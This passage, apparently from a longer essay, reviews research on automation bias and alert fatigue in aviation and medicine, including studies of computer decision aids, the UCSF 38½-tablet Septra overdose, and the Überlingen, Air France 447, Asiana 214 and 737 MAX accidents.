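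The automation also failed several times to carry out a routine change, such as loading a new altitude or radio frequency, and gave no warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Because every pilot had the automation, the experiment could not show how many they would have missed without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They asked 80 students to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching a set of gauges and responding to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that announced when a response was due. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but imperfect. The aid then missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

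Students without the aid missed 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce, whereas students with it missed 41%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though a correct gauge was in front of them. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on this research, concludes that students missed these events because they had the aid, rather than because they were generally prone to complacency. It also reports that students with the aid did modestly better on the events the aid handled correctly. As with the endoscopists in the first section, the advice prevented some errors and caused others.

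The pilots and students may have erred because they stopped looking at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. *Safety in Avionics* suggests self-doubt as a third possibility, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has detected something the pilot missed. In a further experiment with students, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced omission errors to lapses in attention, and commission errors partly to ignoring other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

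That remedy worked less well with professionals. In the 1998 experiment, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. The link may exist only because careful pilots also feel accountable.

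Airliners have two pilots, who can check each other's work. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces errors by comparing two-person student crews with students working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to report and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions but had no effect on how often they missed unreported events, probably because people can learn to check a message when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when no message appears.

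Mosier and colleagues repeated the test with professional crews in *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001). The crews made the same errors, and they did no better with training or with on-screen reminders to verify the automation. Some crews also remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Two people who read the same display and trust it equally don't provide two independent checks. This matters for hospitals, where a prescription usually passes through three professionals who all read it from one record.

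### Heart tracings and mammograms

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) tested how doctors were influenced by the automatic interpretation that electrocardiograph machines print above their tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The machines had been printing these interpretations for years. Thirty doctors training in internal medicine read 18 tracings, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. The researchers compared their answers with findings that cardiologists had agreed on.

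Overall, the interpretations raised the share of findings that the doctors identified correctly from 49% to 55%. But when an interpretation was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 68% of the time, while doctors who read the same tracings without it reached the same wrong conclusion 35% of the time. So about half of the agreement with wrong interpretations came from the difficulty of the tracings, and the rest came from the computer's influence.

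A later Swedish study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019), examined 988 primary care patients whose tracings the software had labelled as showing one of these two irregular heart rhythms. Doctors often treat them with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The software was wrong in 89 patients, or 9%. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need.

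The software was wrong about 9% of these patients and the doctors missed 40% of the errors, so by the formula in the first section, about 3.6% of patients kept a false diagnosis. The doctors caught most of the errors, which is better than the laboratory studies might suggest. However, the researchers could not tell from patient records whether a doctor had studied the tracing and agreed with the software or had read only the printed label. The study also leaves out patients whose irregular rhythm the software failed to detect.

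The main concern in mammography was missed disease. Computer-aided detection programs of the period placed marks, called prompts, on areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. Readers were supposed to examine the images themselves first, then check the prompts for anything they had overlooked, without taking the lack of a prompt as reassurance. If readers followed this procedure strictly, a program that missed a cancer could do no harm, because they would still rely on their own examination.

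Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers examined mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, with prompts from a CAD program. Another 19 readers then examined the same images without prompts. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the program had missed or marked in the wrong place. Readers with the prompts found fewer cancers than those without them. The difference was largest for cancers that the program had left unmarked, of which readers found 21% with the prompts and 46% without them.

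The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap. The test also contained far more cancers, and far more computer errors, than ordinary screening. The result is still evidence against the assumption that readers will ignore the absence of a prompt. They likely used the prompts to decide how hard to look, or treated a faint shadow with no prompt as probably harmless.

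*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an earlier trial in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. The average across all readers had shown little effect. The new analysis separated the readers by ability and the cancers by difficulty. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the program raised the detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered the detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points.

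The second group had only six readers, so the true drop could have been anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. But a drop makes sense, because strong readers would find the easy cancers anyway, and their own judgement on hard ones was often better than the program's. A hospital that measured only average performance would see little or no benefit and could miss the loss among its best readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports similar falls in accuracy when newer machine-learning tools give wrong advice, though the evidence comes mostly from small or non-randomised studies.

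### Errors that order entry made easier

While radiologists were testing prompts, hospitals were replacing handwritten prescriptions with computerised order entry, in which a doctor chooses the drug, dose and timing on a screen. This removed illegible handwriting and let software check each order for allergies, interactions and unusual doses. Many people in patient safety expected it to prevent much of the harm from prescribing. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government agency, that in countless accident reviews someone had said computers would have helped.

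*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) describes 22 ways in which one widely used order-entry system made medication errors more likely at an American teaching hospital. The researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, held focus groups and interviews, and watched staff at work.

Several errors came from reasonable readings of the screen. The system listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors took the listed size as a guide to the dose. If a drug's usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, a doctor could order 10 mg, thinking that was the usual dose. Stopping a drug and starting one were also separate steps, so a doctor who changed a dose could enter the new order and forget to cancel the old one, and the patient might receive both. Such duplicates were hard to notice because a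 doctor might have to go through many screens to see all of a patient's drugs.

Critics pointed out that Koppel and colleagues had mostly counted risks that staff reported, without measuring how many patients were harmed or how many errors the old paper system had caused. The study therefore could not show that computerised ordering was more dangerous than paper, but it did show that a program can work as designed and still lead a doctor to enter a wrong order, much as the Strasbourg cockpit panel had made a speed look like an angle.

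A default value, which the program fills in unless someone changes it, can have the same effect. In a case published by PSNet, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who did not know the ordering system prescribed 500 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin three times a day, the hospital's default frequency for the drug. The resident overrode the program's high-dose warning. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a warning as well, and the community pharmacy did not question the prescription. The patient suffered temporary poisoning, and the hospital changed the default to once a day.

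### When dismissing a warning is reasonable

The phenytoin warning was correct, and the resident's response to it was common. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In one large study, 3.5 million prescriptions set off 233,537 alerts. Doctors overrode more than 90% of the drug interaction alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Technology Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

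The rates have hardly fallen since. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (2020) says they were still as high as they had been more than a decade earlier, despite international efforts to improve alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites earlier studies to say that they can exceed 90%. A single overall rate would mean little because hospitals use different software with different thresholds.

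A high override rate is alarming only if the alerts deserved attention. That depends on the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. This share can be very low even when the software is fairly accurate, because dangerous prescriptions are rare. Suppose that 1 prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a program flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 prescriptions, it would produce 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Its positive predictive value would be less than 2%, so doctors would be right to override more than 98% of its alerts.

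Whether the doctor should do so also depends on what is at stake. A simple rule is to examine an alert when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is true, *H* is the harm that examining it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of examining it, mainly time taken from other patients. If each alert in the example took 20 seconds to read, the doctors would together spend about 28 hours on them, or 19 minutes for every dangerous prescription. That is a good use of time if the danger is a fatal overdose and a poor one if it is a mild rash.

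The rule only helps a doctor who can estimate *H* before reading the alert. When a program shows a possibly fatal dose and a trivial interaction in the same kind of box, the doctor has to read both or dismiss both. Each doctor in the example would also see about 55 false alerts for every true one, and would rarely learn which were true. Under these conditions people develop what van der Sijs and colleagues call alert fatigue. The alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians wrongly override the important ones along with the rest.

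An eye surgeon named Rao told the trade magazine EyeWorld (2017) about seeing one kind of irrelevant alert five to ten times a day and learning exactly where to click to remove it. Rao worried about dismissing a genuine warning of a patient's antibiotic allergy out of the same habit. Colleagues complained that the software applied warnings about tablets to eye drops, which contain the same drugs but affect the rest of the body much less.

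Clinicians may ignore a correct alert if it appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly with the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and 92% of those overrides were appropriate, perhaps because allergy lists contain many old or mistaken entries. They overrode 78% of recommendations based on a patient's kidney function, and only 12% of those overrides were appropriate.

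Clinicians in that study therefore dismissed the two kinds of alert at almost the same rate, although one kind was usually inappropriate and the other usually appropriate. This is strong evidence that clinicians who get used to dismissing bad alerts also dismiss good ones. The similar rates also mean that a hospital cannot judge its alerts by the override rate alone.

Habit can explain misplaced trust in the same way. The Swedish heart software was right in 91% of its positive readings, so a doctor who accepted every one would usually be correct. Like a doctor who dismisses unreliable alerts, that doctor is relying on experience and will be wrong in the exceptional case. Telling clinicians to trust computers more would lead them to ignore fewer alerts but follow more wrong advice, unless something on the screen helped them recognise the exceptions.

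Good alerts change prescribing. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites an American hospital where dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs cut tenfold dosing errors from 5% to 3% of prescriptions. It is less clear how much harm ignored alerts cause, and PSNet has noted that few studies measure it. The *Boston Globe* counted more than 200 hospital deaths between 2005 and 2010 linked to unheeded alarms on patient monitors, but those alarms signal a change in the patient's condition rather than a problem with a prescription.

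### How one tablet became 38½

In 2013, both failures happened one after the other at UCSF's children's hospital. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that weakened his immune system came in for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but that evening a nurse gave him 38½. Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and described the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

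**The order.** A resident had first ordered the drug by body weight, in milligrams per kilogram. A pharmacist asked her to change the order so that it came to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed "160", but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, writes that the program kept the unit last used, while EyeWorld describes the unit as the default for children under 40 kg. The two explanations are compatible, since the boy weighed about 38.6 kg and the first order had used that unit. The program multiplied:

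160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, and 6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The order rounded this to 38½. Because each tablet contained 160 mg, the number of tablets equaled the boy's weight in kilograms. The resident's slip was a mode error, as described in the previous section, because "160" would have been correct with the other unit selected.

The program warned the doctor that the dose was too high. She was busy with other sick children, took the alert for another meaningless interruption and clicked it away. She was also making a correction that a pharmacist had asked for, so she believed a specialist in drug doses had already settled the amount.

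The order went back to the pharmacy, where a second alert appeared. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three others, and alerts came up on about every other medication. The pharmacist had asked for an order of 160, and the number 160 was on the screen. Wachter said the staff saw what they expected to see, reading the number correctly but missing the unit (Seegert, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, 2015). The pharmacist took this to be the corrected order, now signed by a doctor, and approved it.

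A $7 million robot picked and packed the tablets. It followed the approved order and did not check whether the amount made sense. Before the hospital bought it, a technician would have poured the tablets from a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would probably have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Nobody had listed this check as one of the technician's duties, so the hospital could remove it without noticing.

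The nurse scanned the first tablet's barcode at the bedside. The scanner confirmed that it was the right drug for the right patient and indicated that 38 more tablets were due. Barcode checks compare what the nurse is about to give with what the doctor ordered, which prevents the common error of picking up the wrong drug. Wachter writes that the barcode's job is "to defend the order". The check doesn't show whether the order itself is right, just as a pilot's correct readback doesn't show whether the assigned altitude is right.

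The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward that night. According to EyeWorld, she had previously given Septra only as a liquid or through a drip, so she had less sense of how many tablets were normal. She still found the number strange. The World (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had handled the order, and she believed the barcode would show for certain whether it was right. The boy was not surprised, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take many pills before the procedure.

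He swallowed them all. Later he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The hospital's many layers of protection were not independent. The doctor trusted the pharmacist's request, the pharmacist trusted the doctor's signature, and the nurse trusted both of them and the scanner. The robot and the scanner both took the dose from the order, so neither provided an independent check on it. The nurse was the first person to notice the actual number of tablets, but by then she had more apparent confirmation that the dose was right than anyone before her.

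Reviewers disagree about how much to blame the staff. Salber writes that they apparently relied on the computer more than on common sense. Wachter emphasises the design of the system and a hospital culture in which a junior nurse did not feel free to stop the process. The hospital dismissed no one. Wachter told PSNet that he counts an ignored alert as harm from technology if the clinician had already seen 57 others that day, although many people would classify it as human error. The classification affects whether a hospital retrains the nurse or changes the order screen.

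A paper order would have prevented this error. Seegert reports Wachter's point that a handwritten order would have given just the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. Wachter still believes that computers have made hospitals safer overall, and says he would not go to one without electronic records and barcoding. Paper orders had their own errors, such as unreadable doses, and came with no alerts to catch them.

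The hospital later changed its software and procedures. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* (2011) had already described one safeguard, in a system designed for children's prescriptions. A doctor who enters a dose outside the permitted range must type the same figure again instead of clicking "OK". This catches typing errors, such as 1,600 for 160, and makes it harder to dismiss a warning by reflex. It might not have helped at UCSF, where the resident meant to type "160" and could have typed it twice. A program that asked her to type the total dose, 6,176 mg, or the number of tablets would have made her copy out the figure that was wrong.

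## 2002–2020: Airliner accidents with conflicting, silent or misleading warnings

The doctor, pharmacist and nurse at UCSF all relied on the same wrong order. Airline crews in this period sometimes received conflicting information instead, when a warning contradicted the controller or several simultaneous warnings seemed to point to different faults. The warning and control systems still followed fixed rules, like those at Strasbourg and Cali, but airliners now carried more such systems, and some could give the crew instructions or move the controls without a command from them. Flight recorders let investigators compare the systems' actions with the crews' words and actions almost second by second.

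### Überlingen: opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane from Bergamo to Brussels were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at high altitude a voice announces "traffic, traffic" when less than 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds the system gives an order, called a resolution advisory. The units in the two aircraft coordinate their orders, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

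The official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. As its crew began to do so, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the climb command. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the crew continued to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

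The controller had no display of TCAS orders, so he did not know that the Boeing was descending too, or that he was contradicting the order in the Tupolev's cockpit. Pilots were supposed to report such orders by radio, but the Boeing's copilot was away from his seat, and the crew's report came 23 seconds after the order. The controller did not hear it. Both pilots had transmitted at once, which garbled the first part, and the second part coincided with a call from another aircraft on a different frequency. He had already seen the Tupolev start to descend and had turned back to that other aircraft, a late arrival he was handling from a second workstation.

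The Tupolev's crew knew of both the controller's order and the TCAS order, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS had very likely given the other aircraft the opposite of the order it gave them. The controller also told them that the traffic was to their right, when it was to their left.

The controller had also lost the visual alert that normally warned of converging aircraft, because technicians were working on the radar system that night. He did not know this, and his screen did not show that the alert was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but the main lines were down because of the same work and the backup line was faulty.

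The Tupolev's crew did not follow TCAS, but their manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said. Both crews did what they had learned, and because their training differed, both aircraft descended.

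A near miss over Japan 17 months earlier had exposed this weakness. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS issued an order to climb, but the crew obeyed the controller. A nearby DC-10 was also descending, on an order from its own TCAS. The 747's crew dived abruptly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

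Stronger ICAO procedures took effect in November 2003, emphasising that pilots should follow a TCAS order and never manoeuvre against it. The rule means a crew doesn't have to judge which instruction is better in the half-minute they have left. It also protects the coordination between the two aircraft, which fails if only one crew obeys. A version of the TCAS software published in 2008 can reverse an order in more situations where one aircraft is following the other up or down. The BFU also wanted aircraft to transmit TCAS orders automatically to controllers, which would have told the Zurich controller what orders the crews were receiving.

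### Air France 447: a warning that stopped too soon

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall.

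The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. According to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the first fault, but the aircraft never came out of the stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

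The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds when it stopped, just after the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At such a steep angle, the probes measured speeds below 60 knots. The system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed, so it could not give a stall warning.

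About half a minute later, the copilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning started again. Because the warning had stopped while the stall was getting worse and returned when he made the correct input, it would mislead a pilot who judged his actions by it.

It isn't clear how much this reversal contributed to the accident because, as AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out, the pilots never mentioned the warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew may have thought the warnings were false or taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. Either belief would be understandable in a crew that had just lost its speed readings, and a pilot who feared overspeed would have had a reason to keep the nose up.

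The silence cannot explain the first minute, when the warning was correct and the copilot kept pulling the nose up. It is a better explanation for what came later. The captain returned just as the clearest sign of the stall was about to disappear, and the aircraft had no angle-of-attack display to replace it. The two copilots had also stopped working as a team. One took over the controls and the other took them back almost immediately, neither announcing it.

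Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies, and work to replace them had begun two days before the accident. The European aviation regulator had earlier decided not to require the replacement. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training and cockpit design. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, they included a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

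### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that did not wake up

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with its runway in view. It was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb instead. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot's actions put it into "hold" mode, in which it does not control speed.

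None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109. The selected approach speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft was below it for 28 seconds before the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. By then the aircraft was less than 100 feet above the ground and too slow to climb away. It hit a seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

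The Asiana pilots were counting on a feature called "wakeup", which turns on the autothrottle if the aircraft becomes too slow. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox reported that all three believed it should have engaged and maintained the approach speed. But wakeup did not work in hold mode, an exception Boeing had designed so that pilots could adjust the thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle. The protection would have been available if the crew had switched the autothrottle off completely, but it was still on.

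Many other 777 pilots did not know this either. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the simulator training demonstrated wakeup without showing when it would fail. One Asiana instructor had come across the exception several times during approaches and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying that day, but his warning never reached the company's manuals or Boeing. The pilot had heard of the exception once, but the demonstration and his everyday experience led him to expect the autothrottle to protect him.

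The word "HOLD" did appear in green in front of each pilot. Pilots often miss such labels, as the mode errors of the 1990s had shown. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cited Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one. In a 1995 simulator experiment, 11 of 12 pilots flew well off their intended path after researchers changed the vertical mode without a command, although the display announced every change normally.

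The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. When the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (displays that show how to steer) are off, the 777's autothrottle returns to controlling speed. Some pilots at the airline routinely switched both flight directors off and then turned one back on. The Asiana crew followed this routine, but the NTSB found that the two flight directors were never off at the same time.

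The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's mishandling of the descent and failure to monitor speed, and listed the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. Cox found it hard to understand why no one acted in time, since the runway lights and cockpit instruments both showed that the aircraft was too low. But he also said that the airline wanted pilots to use as much automation as possible, and that the crew had good records and had followed this policy throughout their careers. Fatigue and the effort of correcting a bad approach left them less attention for monitoring the speed, which they thought the autothrottle was controlling.

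The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle, including a demonstration of when it would not protect the aircraft. It also called for a design review and for work on alerts for aircraft becoming dangerously slow and low. The investigators recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly manually more often.

Boeing changed the software so that wakeup also works in hold mode, but the update introduced a fault that could keep the autothrottle from disconnecting when a pilot pushed the levers forward, expecting to take over. In one case, this left an aircraft too slow as it abandoned a landing. Almost 11 years after a crew had waited for an autothrottle that stayed inactive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) made a further update mandatory for 353 aircraft registered in the United States. It gave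 airlines 36 months to install the update.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and several alarms

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

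*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the previous 737 by reproducing its pitching behaviour and the forces a pilot felt on the control column. The two models shared much of their certification, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

Alarms confused the crew of Lion Air flight 610 before MCAS activated. The 737 has separate sensors, computers and displays for the captain's side and the first officer's side. If one side fails, the crew can use the other, but they have to work out which is right. On flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings, and the computers on that side used them as if they were correct.

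As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake loudly, warning of an imminent stall. Seconds later, alerts showed that readings from the aircraft's two sides differed for altitude, airspeed and the pressure used to create the feel of the controls. One false reading caused all of these warnings, but no message connected them. While the column kept shaking, the crew had to consider whether the aircraft was about to stall, the speed was wrong or something else had failed.

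The captain asked the first officer to begin the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must memorize. The first officer did not respond, and later had trouble finding the written checklist. Barshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to stress, which reduces how much information a person can keep in mind. This inference is reasonable, but a cockpit recording gives only indirect evidence of what a pilot was thinking. There is no evidence that the crew completed the checklist, which could have shown them which speed was correct and that the aircraft was not close to a stall.

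MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it was armed when the crew raised them, as they would after any normal take-off. Soon afterwards, it began to trim the nose down, moving the stabiliser to a position that pushed the nose lower and held it there.

The 737 already had a defence against unwanted trim. An autopilot fault, for example, might keep the electric motor running and drive the aircraft into a dive. If the pilot pulled back on the column, a switch under the cockpit floor stopped the motor. MCAS was designed to operate while the pilot was pulling back, so this switch would have stopped it every time. The designers therefore disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. The rule can be written as

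*the floor switch stops the motor = the column opposes the trim AND MCAS is not active*

This rule always gives the same result for the same two conditions, so an engineer who knows both can predict exactly what the motor will do. The pilots could feel the position of the column, but the cockpit had no indication that MCAS was active. The same pull on the column would stop a nose-down movement caused by the autopilot but not an identical movement caused by MCAS. Barshi and colleagues call this "apparent non-determinism", because behaviour that the design fully determines looks unpredictable to someone who cannot see one of its conditions.

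They classify it as a form of mode error, but the Lion Air crew were in a worse position than the crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco, who missed a label that was on the display. The MAX displayed no label for MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots could not have understood one without being told the system existed.

After the first activation, the captain ordered the flaps partly down again and corrected the trim. MCAS stopped, and the crew could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down. Someone then raised them again, though the published transcript contains no discussion of it. MCAS activated repeatedly. The captain made 21 corrections, each time using a thumb switch on the column to stop the movement and bring the nose back to the right position.

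The captain countered 21 MCAS activations without telling the first officer. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of doing so, with the column shaking throughout the flight. The first officer may therefore not have known that the aircraft stayed level only because the captain kept correcting it. When the captain asked him to take over, the aircraft was flying normally. MCAS then activated again, the first officer used the thumb switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

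The captain had corrected the trim so skillfully that the first officer, who was about to take control, did not see the problem. In Klein and colleagues' terms, the pilots lacked common ground about what was keeping the aircraft in the air. If the captain had said something like "the trim keeps running forward and I keep bringing it back", the first officer might have known enough to continue the corrections, even if neither man knew the cause.

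Another crew had landed the same aircraft safely the evening before. Faced with the same fault, they switched off the electric trim motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand. This shows that pilots could recover without understanding MCAS, but it is weaker evidence that most crews would, partly because an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

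**What Boeing expected pilots to do.** During certification, Boeing classed mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, pull back on the column, correct with the thumb switch and turn off the stabilizer motor if the movement continued. A US congressional investigation later found that Boeing had expected pilots to react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

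Boeing also tested its assumption in conditions that were too easy. US accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing's test pilots had faced only an unexpected stabiliser movement. Boeing had not simulated a failed sensor as the cause, so the pilots had no shaking control column or alerts about disagreeing instruments. The tests therefore did not measure how pilots respond to several problems with no obvious connection, which is what the Lion Air crew faced.

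Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second accident. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software, which compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree too much. MCAS can now activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots must also practise with the system in a simulator. A failed sensor can still make one column shake and set off the disagreement alerts, but it can no longer make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down.

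In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. For significant design changes, the safety assessment has to use realistic pilot response times and consider the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft. This requirement addresses the gap in Boeing's tests, although regulators still have to decide which response times are realistic when several alarms sound at once.

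To find such gaps earlier, Barshi and colleagues propose that designers draw a formal model of what the machine does, compare it with what the pilot can know, and mark every place where one action can lead to two outcomes. Degani had used much the same method on a car's cruise control in the 1990s. In 2003, researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins reported using software to search a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot. They found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored. Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it does not prove that the method would have caught the MCAS problem. But the analysis required only the design of the trim system, which Boeing had before the MAX carried passengers.

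### The accidents that automation prevented

Flying became much safer in the decades when these systems spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX accidents, one died for every 13.7 million boardings, a risk about 39 times lower.

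Automation accounts for some of the improvement in safety, but these figures cannot show how much, because engines, weather forecasts, radar coverage, maintenance and pilot training also got better over the same years. Safety officials and researchers have generally considered automation's contribution large. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014), Christopher Hart, the acting chairman of the NTSB, said "automation has made aviation safer" when he announced the findings on Asiana 214. Cox cites a joint government and industry working group that reached a similar conclusion in 2013. The group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene.

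Accident reports are poor evidence of whether automation makes flying safer overall, because investigators write them only when something has gone wrong. Suppose that automation prevents 40 crashes in a decade and contributes to five. Investigators will write five reports about crews confused by automation, and none about the 40 flights that landed normally. They would write the same five reports if automation had prevented no crashes.

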